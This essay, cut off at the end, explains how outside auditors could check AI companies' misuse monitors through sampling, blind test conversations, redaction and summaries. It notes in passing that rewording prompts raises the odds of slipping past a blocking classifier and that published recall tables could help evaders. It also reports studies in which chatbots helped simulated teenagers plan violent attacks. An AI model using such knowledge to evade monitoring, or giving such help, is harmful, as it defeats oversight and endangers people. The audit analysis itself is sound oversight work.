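# How outside auditors can verify an AI company's safety monitoring without reading users' conversations

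## What auditors would check and what must stay private

Companies that offer AI models to the public, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use automated and human checks to detect harmful uses, such as planning an attack, writing malware, running a scam or producing sexual material involving children. These checks are called safety monitoring. The companies publish some of the results, such as how many accounts they closed in half a year, but the evidence behind those results is in users' conversations, which outsiders cannot read.

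*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that conversations with an AI model can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships in a way that bank records do not. An outside auditor, meaning a person or body that is independent of the company and tests its claims against evidence, therefore has to work without reading them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, gives two reasons for using outside auditors in its guide *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. They can validate the claims of a company's staff, and they can ask important questions that the staff missed.

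### How the monitoring works

Monitoring starts while the model is still answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a two-tier scan for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. A fast classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, flags messages that touch either subject. A second model then reasons about where the answer falls in a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The second model checks only flagged messages, so the scan can't catch anything the classifier misses. For other kinds of harm, OpenAI has other tools, such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.

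A flag is a monitor's mark that a conversation or account may involve misuse. Some flags come from a single message and others from a pattern, because a user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps spread over several sessions or accounts. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI wrote in an autumn 2025 threat report that it focuses more on how malicious users behave over time than on isolated exchanges. Accounts that pass a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can choose to attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

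OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained human reviewers who read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour. They decide whether the exchange breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dismissed. They have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. A flagged conversation has therefore already lost some privacy inside the company, and an audit would add another reader. For child-safety monitoring, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that expert review happens only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Reviewers who work this way can correct false alarms but may never see a case that the classifier missed.

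If the reviewers find a serious violation, the company bans the account and the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. Milder measures include extra monitoring and a more restricted version of the model. A small share of cases goes to a more detailed investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. De Mello Barreto wrote in March 2025 that US law permits such emergency disclosures but does not clearly require them. US providers must, however, report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a national clearinghouse, although they have no duty to search for it.

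AI companies send some reports to authorities and publish others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to checking whether applicable laws require it to report each AI safety incident. Published reports include counts of enforcement actions, case studies of notable misuse, and disclosures required by law, such as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

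All these stages leave records, which together form the company's log of conversations, flags and actions taken. An auditor who never sees the live system depends on the log and therefore on its completeness, meaning that nothing relevant is left out. Some gaps exist by agreement, because certain business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the company does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them.

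### An example company

Real companies publish too little information to work through a full audit, so this example uses an invented company. In one month, the company handles 100 million conversations, and its monitor flags 20,000 of them, or one in 5,000. Reviewers read all 20,000 and confirm 2,000 as serious misuse, each from a different account. The company announces that its monitor has a recall of 90%.

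Recall is the share of all real misuse that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse. The company can calculate precision from its own files. Of the 20,000 flagged conversations, 2,000 were real misuse, so precision is 10%. Precision this low is common when a monitor looks for something rare. The other 18,000 conversations came from people the monitor misjudged, such as novelists, security researchers and worried parents, or from people whose offence was minor.

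Recall is harder, because it depends on a number that nobody has counted. If 2,000 confirmed cases are 90% of the total, the total is 2,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 2,222, and the monitor missed about 222. Those 222 lie among 99,980,000 conversations that no reviewer opened, roughly one in 450,000. The claim could be far off without disturbing any figure the company can count:

| True recall | All serious misuse | Missed cases | Missed cases among unflagged conversations |
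|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,222 | 222 | 1 in 450,000 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

In every row the company has 20,000 flags, 2,000 confirmed cases and 2,000 accounts to ban. An auditor who verified all three numbers would still not know which row describes the company.

### Five kinds of claim

Companies make several different claims about their monitoring, and the evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on another.

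A coverage claim states which traffic the monitor sees. The GPT-6 Astra system card states that the two-tier misuse scan runs "for all conversations", but the scan covers only two subjects, so this is not evidence that OpenAI scans all conversations for fraud. The same document describes a separate monitor that looks for the model itself acting outside the user's instructions. OpenAI does not run that monitor on Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces software developers use to reach the model. In another interface, the monitor can check certain requests individually but cannot join them into one continuous record. To verify a coverage claim, an auditor needs a list of every route by which text reaches the model and some assurance that the list is complete. Coverage also affects what the other numbers mean. If the example company ran its monitor on half its traffic, and misuse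 were equally common in both halves, a recall of 90% where the monitor ran would be 45% overall.

Accuracy claims are about precision and recall. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a monitor for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. It blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. This figure measures recall on prompts that OpenAI had assembled. OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't account for people who try again with different wording. If every rewording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who tried fifty times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

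The choice of test material matters just as much. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI evaluated its misuse monitor on borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, on conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and on synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. Because such cases are hard, the measured recall may be lower than the true recall. But the test leaves out misuse that nobody at the company has noticed, unless someone happens to imagine it, and this omission raises the measured recall. An outsider cannot tell which effect is larger.

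Prevalence claims state how common something is among users or messages. The best-known example concerns distress rather than misuse, but the measurement problem is the same. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its chief executive put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

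OpenAI warned that the estimates might "change materially" as its methods developed, and compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users each week would put 0.1% of all users in the category even if nobody belonged there, which is more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania. A trustworthy estimate has to correct for such errors, but the post gives no error rates that would show readers how OpenAI did so.

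The next day, Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, asked the company for proof in a New York Times opinion article, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had mitigated the mental-health problems of ChatGPT users and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler replied that the company should prove it had mitigated those problems. He called the new statistics a small step, objected that they lacked the historical comparison needed to show whether anything had improved, and asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly. A week after OpenAI's post, Georgetown Law (2025) published a response by Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies. They complained that OpenAI had neither described its method in detail nor committed to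 regular updates, and they called for independent audits that government agencies would conduct or at least be able to review.

Claims about actions taken are the most common in public reports, perhaps because a company only has to count them. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the same months of 2025, it reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 overturned bans. Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%.

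The 2025 page tied bans to breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 page also names the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use the product. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country and someone who asks for help with a weapon may each count as one banned account, so the sixteenfold rise in bans should not be read as a sixteenfold rise in misuse. The appeal figures can't be used to calculate precision, the share of bans that were correct, because most banned users never appeal and those who do are not a random sample. Even the plain counts leave questions for an auditor. Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, but the three categories on the page add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports without a category. There may be a simple explanation, which someone with access to the log could find in an afternoon.

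The remaining kind of claim describes a single incident, including what one user did, when the monitor detected it and how the company responded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects such accounts. The company says it chose them because they were notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse. An auditor can test whether each account is true, but even many true accounts can't establish the monitor's recall, which is the share of all misuse it catches.

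### Whom the audit must guard against

The company has both the strongest motive and the most opportunity to slant the evidence. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier essay in which Adler wrote that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. A company could falsify its records, for instance by deleting awkward conversations before the auditor arrives, but milder methods would be enough. The example company could offer a quiet month for inspection, run a stricter monitor during the audit, or narrow its definition of serious misuse so that some of the 222 missed cases no longer count as misses. The incentive can also discourage a company from looking for problems at all, which would leave its logs accurate but nearly empty. De Mello Barreto observed that a law requiring companies to report only the problems they discover may lead some of them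 to search less.

Auditors also pose a privacy risk. An auditor who read all 20,000 flagged conversations at the example company would read 18,000 in which reviewers had found no serious misuse, and searching for missed cases would mean reading conversations that are almost all innocent. Any of these could leak through carelessness, theft or malice. An auditor with unrestricted access to the log could also look up a neighbour or a politician, or pursue questions that have nothing to do with safety. Confidentiality agreements offer limited protection because, as OpenMined argues, it is nearly impossible to control what people do with information once they have it. The guide proposes letting auditors obtain approved answers without obtaining the data.

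Outsiders who see only the audit's published results could also learn things that should stay private. Suppose the example company released its confirmed cases by occupation and district, and one entry showed a single veterinarian. If the district had only one veterinarian, everybody there would know who it was, even though nobody had leaked a conversation. Published results could also help people evade the monitor. A table of recall by type of misuse would inform the public, but it would also show criminals which type the monitor catches least often.

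### Private conversations and company secrets

OpenMined lists privacy, security and intellectual property as separate risks of an audit. The distinction matters because companies can easily conflate them when they decline to share something. Users have an interest in keeping their conversations private, and the company has an interest in keeping its models, classifiers and surrounding code from competitors. Some details also need protection for the safety of the public. For example, OpenAI omits part of its internal report on safeguards from the published version because attackers might find it useful.

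A measure that protects users' privacy may not protect the company's secrets, and the reverse is also true. If the example company removed names and addresses from a flagged conversation, it would protect the user to some extent, but the auditor could still learn from the flag how the monitor decides what to flag. If the auditor promised in writing never to describe the classifier to a competitor, the company's secret would be safer, but a stranger would still be reading the user's conversation. A company can show its own code to anyone it likes, but for users' conversations, technology companies typically rely on the consent in their privacy policies. De Mello Barreto notes that critics often question whether such consent is legally sufficient.

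An auditor can use this distinction to judge whether privacy justifies a company's refusal to share something. The score at which the example company's monitor raises a flag and the written definition of serious misuse that its reviewers apply contain no user data. Users' privacy is therefore not a reason to withhold them, though the company may have commercial or security reasons to show them only in confidence. Privacy is a very good reason to withhold the text of the 18,000 flagged conversations that turned out not to be serious misuse.

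## Measuring what the monitor misses: samples and test conversations

An auditor can check the example company's precision by looking only at its flags. Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the 20,000 flagged conversations at random and judges 40 of them to be serious misuse. Precision is then about 10%, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from 7% to 13%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, call auditing precision "qualitatively difficult but statistically simple". The difficulty is deciding what counts as misuse. The auditor should sample from all the flags, including the 18,000 that the company's reviewers did not confirm, because the reviewers may have dismissed some real cases.

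The auditor should also draw the sample, since the company could leave out awkward conversations. Even a fair sample can't include conversations that the company has already deleted from the log.

Recall depends on the other 99.98 million conversations. Lawyers and librarians who search large document collections have a similar problem, and *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the usual solution. People judge one random sample of the documents the search returned and another of those it did not return, then estimate how many relevant documents each group contains. The example company's reviewers have already read everything the monitor flagged, so almost all the uncertainty is about the unflagged conversations.

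Reporting overall accuracy, the share of all conversations that the monitor sorted correctly, would let a company avoid the problem but can mislead readers. Wei and colleagues built a crude keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, yet it was nearly 95% accurate because most comments were harmless and it didn't flag them. The example company's monitor would be more than 99.9% accurate even if its recall were 20%. The EU's Digital Services Act calls for platforms to report indicators of "accuracy" without defining the word, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read it as precision and recall.

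### Random samples of unflagged conversations

If the company's claim of 90% recall is true, the unflagged conversations include 222 misses. A random sample of 100,000 would contain 0.22 misses on average, and about four in five such samples would contain none. Finding no misses in a sample is therefore only weak evidence for the company's claim.

Under the rule of three, if an event does not occur in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate is p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

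For the example company, 3/100,000 of 99.98 million is about 3,000 misses. With 2,000 confirmed cases and 3,000 misses, recall would be 40%. Larger samples give better limits if they also contain no miss:

| Unflagged conversations read, no miss found | Upper limit on misses | Lower limit on recall | Chance of this result if recall is really 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 40% | 80% |
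| 500,000 | 600 | 77% | 33% |
| 1,350,000 | 222 | 90% | 5% |

To support the company's claim, the auditor would have to read about 1.35 million conversations and find no misses. At a minute per conversation, that would take one person roughly 12 years of full-time work. The test is also unfair to an honest company. If there are 222 misses, the sample should contain about three of them, so a company whose recall is exactly 90% would fail 19 times out of 20. It would need a recall of about 99% to have a three-in-four chance of passing.

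Finding three misses would not refute the claim. The auditor's best estimate would then be 222 misses and a recall of 90%. But the result would also be consistent with as many as about 570 misses, so the auditor could vouch only for a recall of at least 78%.

Estimating the number of misses takes even more reading than putting an upper limit on it. By the formula that Wei and colleagues use, an auditor needs about 96,000 labelled items to estimate a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20%. At the example company's rate of one in 450,000, the auditor would need about 30 million, nearly a third of the month's traffic, even after correcting for the sample being such a large share of the total. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) also concludes that simple random sampling becomes impractical for measuring a classifier's recall when the items it looks for are rare.

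An upper limit is easy to misread as an estimate. A headline saying that the company "may have missed 3,000 cases" would be true even of a perfect monitor if the auditor had read only 100,000 conversations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such deliberately cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what is already known about the rate and updates it with the sample. This method suits a hospital with records of similar operations. In an audit, the company and its critics would probably start from very different beliefs, and a sample with no misses would do little to bring those beliefs closer.

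### Looking where misses are likely

An auditor can read far fewer conversations by concentrating on suspicious ones. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the conversations into groups, called strata, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. One way to form the groups is to run another classifier over the unflagged conversations, set to pick out anything even faintly suspicious. Most of what it picks out will be innocent, which is acceptable because the classifier only directs the search and no user loses an account because of it.

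Suppose the broad classifier picks out 1 million unflagged conversations, and these contain 200 of the 222 misses. That is one miss in 5,000 conversations, compared with one in 450,000 among all unflagged conversations. A random sample of 50,000 from this group would contain about 10 misses. Since the auditor read one in 20 of the group's conversations, the estimate for the whole group is 200. With so few cases, chance still matters, and a count of 10 is consistent with anywhere from about 96 to 368 misses in the group. Counting only these misses, recall would be between 84% and 95%. The auditor still learns far more from this sample than from 100,000 conversations drawn from all unflagged conversations.

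These figures assume a very good broad classifier, one that makes misses 90 times as common in the group it picks out. Published gains are smaller. Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks moderators had removed on six Reddit forums, using eight strata and 50 labelled comments from each. Stratification cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. (Estimated recall ran from about 10% on a politics forum to 84% on a legal-advice forum, and these are upper limits, because the researchers had to assume that every removal was correct.)

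*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that has done better. It measures daily how many views go to content that breaks the site's rules. The system is more likely to select items with more views and higher risk scores, and it weights each selected item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples that ignored the risk score. Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, the confidence interval was almost three times as wide at the most aggressive setting as at the one Pinterest uses.

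The weak point is the remainder, the 98.98 million conversations that neither classifier picked out, which in the example contain 22 misses. An auditor who reads none of them has no evidence about that number, because the 10 misses found elsewhere would be just as likely if the remainder contained 22,000. Reading 50,000 of them would help a little. If the auditor found no misses, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5,900 misses in the remainder, and recall could still be as low as 25%. If by bad luck the sample contained one of the 22, it would stand for nearly 2,000 conversations and pull the estimated recall down to about 48%. A poor broad classifier does not bias a stratified estimate, as Wei and colleagues point out, but only if the auditor samples every group.

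To say more about the remainder, the auditor has to assume something about the broad classifier. The auditor can run it on the 2,000 confirmed cases and, if it picks out 1,800 of them, might assume that it also picked out 90% of the misses. The 200 misses it found would then be part of a total of 222. This assumption is doubtful because misses are by definition cases that one classifier failed to recognise, and another classifier, perhaps trained on similar examples, may be more likely to miss them too. If so, there are more misses than estimated, and recall is lower. This is less likely if the auditor builds the broad classifier separately from the company's monitor, but nobody can rule it out from the sample.

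Samples of single conversations can also miss misuse that is visible only across an account's history, because each conversation may be harmless on its own. The auditor can sample whole accounts instead, but then has to read much more about each person.

### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the auditor's judgement of each conversation as correct. In practice people and models make mistakes, and even a few can swamp the result when misuse is rare, as with OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users. Dobi and colleagues give the formula. If θ is the true rate of violations, r the labeller's recall and f the share of innocent items that it wrongly marks as violations, then:

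measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

In the sample of 50,000 from the suspicious group, a labeller that caught every miss but wrongly marked one innocent conversation in 1,000 would mark the 10 real misses and about 50 innocent conversations. The auditor would multiply these 60 by 20, report 1,200 misses and conclude that the company's recall was about 62%, making an accurate claim look badly exaggerated.

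The company benefits when the labeller overlooks real misses. If the labeller overlooked half of them and made no false alarms, the auditor would find five misses, estimate 100 in total and put recall at 95%. A company that does its own labelling can get the same effect by defining serious misuse narrowly.

A known error rate can be subtracted. The standard method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, rearranges the formula:

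θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the labeller marks 60 of 50,000 conversations, overlooks nothing and has an f of 0.1%. The correction then gives the right answer, 200 misses in the group. If the auditor believed that f was 0.11%, the correction would give 100. By Wei and colleagues' figures, the auditor would need about 384,000 labelled conversations to know an error rate of one in 1,000 to within a tenth of its value, which is more than the 50,000 in the sample being corrected.

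It is usually easier to have people check whatever the labeller marks. If a model labels the 50,000 conversations and a person checks the 60 it marks, that person can remove the 50 false alarms after reading 60 private conversations instead of 50,000. A model also makes very large samples possible. The system at Pinterest labels over a million items a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. At that speed, a model could label the random sample of 1.35 million in a day or two, but with the same error rate it would mark about 1,350 innocent conversations along with the three misses, and someone would have to read them all. The model could run in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer, so that nobody sees the conversations it doesn't mark.

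Rereading doesn't find misses that the model fails to mark. The auditor can estimate how many there are by testing the model on cases with known answers, such as the company's confirmed cases. However, these may be easier to spot than the cases the model is likely to overlook.

Human judgement is also imperfect. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three people differed measurably from a single reviewer's decision. The auditor should therefore agree on the written definition with the company before anyone draws a sample. Mixing flagged and unflagged conversations without telling the labellers which are which also helps, because someone who knows that the monitor passed a conversation may be inclined to pass it too.

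### Test conversations

Real misses are scarce, so an auditor can write test conversations instead. These contain no user data, and the auditor knows in advance whether the monitor should flag each one. If the auditor plants 200 conversations that the monitor should flag and it flags 180, the detection rate is 90%, with a confidence interval of about 85% to 93%.

The test should be blind, meaning that neither the company's staff nor its software can tell the planted conversations from real ones, because otherwise the company could watch them more closely. The auditor has to use ordinary accounts, some with weeks of normal activity, and send the conversations at different times and through every route the company says it monitors, including developer interfaces. The company hands over its list of flags before the auditor reveals which accounts were tests, so that it cannot add missing flags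 afterwards. The list need not identify anyone. If the company gives every account a random code that only the account holder can see, the auditor will recognise only its own accounts' codes.

One or two people at the company should probably know that a test is under way, because a convincing threat of violence could lead a reviewer to call the police. They should not know which accounts the auditor is using. The auditor can't test some kinds of monitoring this way. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so an audit of the monitoring for them has to rely on other evidence.

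Making test conversations varied is harder than keeping them secret. Past confirmed cases are a good source, but the monitor is already known to catch cases like those. Cases that the monitor missed and sampling found are better, and specialists in fraud, violent extremism or computer security can add forms of misuse that the company has not yet noticed. The tests should cover different languages, lengths and levels of explicitness. They should also include innocent conversations that resemble misuse, such as a novelist's questions about a murder, because a monitor that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

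Even with a varied set of test conversations, the measured detection rate depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blunt requests for harmful help and 30% of misuse that resembles ordinary work. If nine-tenths of an auditor's tests are blunt requests, the auditor will measure a detection rate of 88.5%. If real misuse is split evenly between the two kinds, the monitor catches only 62.5% of it. The auditor could correct for the difference by weighting each kind by its share of all misuse, but would need to know those shares, which include misuse that nobody has detected.

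Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. If a monitor misses a third of a set of plain, serious cases, the company can't defend a claim that it catches 90% of such cases by disputing the mix of cases in the test. If the monitor flags all of them, the auditor knows that it works and runs on the routes tested, which is useful evidence for a coverage claim, but still doesn't know how much real misuse gets through.

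### Studies with test accounts

Outsiders have already run tests of this kind on chatbots without the companies' help. The most relevant one concerns distress rather than misuse. Parents can link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes notifications meant to help parents know "if something may be seriously wrong". The alert goes to the parent, so a tester who holds both accounts can see whether the monitor reacted, which is a clearer signal than most other monitoring systems give outsiders.

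The study came from a branch of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers on 18 August 2026. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that these conversations lasted up to an hour and no alert arrived. The wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

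The testers also checked whether the teen mode reaches minors who use accounts registered to adults. OpenAI says it can estimate users' ages and move minors to that mode. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from such accounts, hinting that the user was a teenager and eventually stating an age of 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen mode.

OpenAI disputed the findings on alerts. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Linking two accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the institute's director replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. Common Sense Media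 receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, and the institute says it keeps full editorial control.

The disagreement matters because the number of accounts is small. If 12 accounts were fully active and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such conversations is probably below 22%. (The rule of three gives 25%, but it is less accurate for so few trials.) If only four were active, the rate could be as high as 53%. Arranging the test with the company could have prevented the disagreement, since someone there could have confirmed that alerts were working on the accounts before the conversations began.

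Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists judged that 251 of the study's 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource. Dividing the two alerts by 251 gives a recall below 1%, but this may understate the monitor's recall because many prompts can belong to one conversation, for which a single alert might be enough, and a message can justify mentioning a helpline without justifying alerting parents. OpenAI promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations". The stronger finding is that alerts seemed to depend on an account's history. A teenager in crisis for the first time may therefore trigger no alert, and an auditor who uses only new accounts may measure a lower detection rate than the monitor achieves for long-standing users.

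Most other studies have tested the chatbot's answers rather than the monitoring behind them. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys to try 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings, on 10 chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight would help and that only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. In an earlier study, the center posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

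Results like these are alarming, but they don't measure the monitor's recall. The monitor can flag an account for review even when the model gives a harmful answer, or miss a request that the model refuses. An outside tester can't tell whether the monitor flagged the account unless the company bans it or sends a visible alert.

Testers without permission also risk losing their accounts. A review of seven leading AI developers, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), found that none comprehensively protected independent research and that companies often blocked it through their terms of service or by suspending researchers. A suspension would show that the monitor had detected something, but it would also end the test.

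Testers who work with a company get better access, but so far mostly to its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment: independent evaluations of what a model can do, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and trials in which specialists work with the model and report on it. None involves planting test conversations in live traffic to see whether the misuse monitor flags them.

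## Redacted conversations and model-written summaries

The simplest way to let an auditor see real conversations is to delete the names and hand over the text. Privacy specialists call this de-identification. Names, email addresses and phone numbers are direct identifiers, because each points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as an age, a job or a home town, fits many people but can single someone out when combined with others.

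Suppose a user of the example company says they are 47, drive a school bus and live in a town of 20,000 people. About 250 people in such a town are 47. If one in 500 of them drives a school bus, the user is probably the only one, and a neighbour who read the conversation would know whose it was.

If details like these are in a database, the company can delete the columns that hold them or replace exact ages with ten-year bands, but in a conversation they can appear anywhere and in any form. The bus driver might never name the town but mention that the high school burned down last spring, which anyone could look up. To recognise that remark as an identifier, redaction software would need information about what else is public. Direct identifiers are easier to find, but there are many of them. If each of the 20,000 flagged conversations contained five and the software removed 99%, 1,000 would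 remain.

Language models can also infer facts that the text no longer contains. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the age, gender and one symptom of invented patients and asked it to pick each patient's disease from a list. It was right 22% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing among the 47 diseases in the source data. The researchers also asked smaller models to summarise medical conversations without personal information. Claude Haiku 3 still included the patient's age in 22% of its summaries, the gender in 53% and the disease in 49%.

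### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

De-identification has been tried on 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of building its models on their articles without permission, and they wanted the logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their work. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers.

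OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of these 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant. OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument. An auditor would have good reason to refuse a similar offer, because anything the company's search missed would be missing from the evidence. But the order greatly reduced the privacy of people who had no part in the dispute. Techdirt criticized it in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* because nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that anonymization could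 protect them.

Ten days after Stein's ruling, the court complained of too much redaction. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*, report that Wang told OpenAI to redo the work quickly and redact less. In a safety audit, heavy redaction could remove evidence of misuse along with the identifiers. If software deleted every name and address, a stalker's request for help finding a particular woman might look like an ordinary question about public records. A company could also use privacy as an excuse to redact embarrassing material.

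In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of hiding evidence and of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its logs and training data (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026), the publishers also say that OpenAI replaced millions of logs in the sample and that, before they sued, it already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal use. If OpenAI did swap logs, the publishers no longer had the random sample they had negotiated, and they could not have discovered this from the redacted text alone.

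The period a sample covers also matters, because logs from after a change to a system can't show how the system behaved before it. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, all from before the company introduced a filter that blocks copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI said in an October 2026 filing that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). That is about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts can search the same logs with their own methods and dispute the count. Redacted text has a great advantage over a summary because both sides can check the wording themselves.

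A random sample of 20 million conversations would also contain about 44 of the example company's 222 missed cases, enough to place its recall between roughly 87% and 93%. Someone would have to find those 44 without error, and the redaction would have to leave in the words that make them recognisable.

### Project Lily

OpenAI also shows filtered conversations to outside contractors. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media into the programme, known internally as Project Lily. The contractors rate ChatGPT's replies rather than look for misuse, but they receive the kind of material an auditor might. Although they don't see usernames, above the user's message they can see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they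 may live.

OpenAI says that its Privacy Filter model removes personal information first. On its page about the filter, OpenAI warns that the model can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and redact too little when it has little context. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers for users who switch the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers beforehand.

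As the memory summary shows, the data attached to a conversation needs redaction as much as its text. An auditor who samples whole accounts will want to see that data too. The company could replace the username with a random code, so that the auditor can see that 30 conversations came from the same account. But each conversation may add another indirect identifier, and together these may describe one person very precisely.

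An auditor can test redaction software without putting any user at risk. The auditor writes test conversations full of invented names, addresses and local details, sends them through ordinary accounts and compares the company's redacted copies with the originals. The comparison shows which identifiers the software missed and how much evidence it removed.

### How Clio summarises conversations

With Clio, a system that the company now calls Anthropic Insights, Anthropic avoids handing over conversation text at all. AI models read the conversations, and people see only descriptions of large groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

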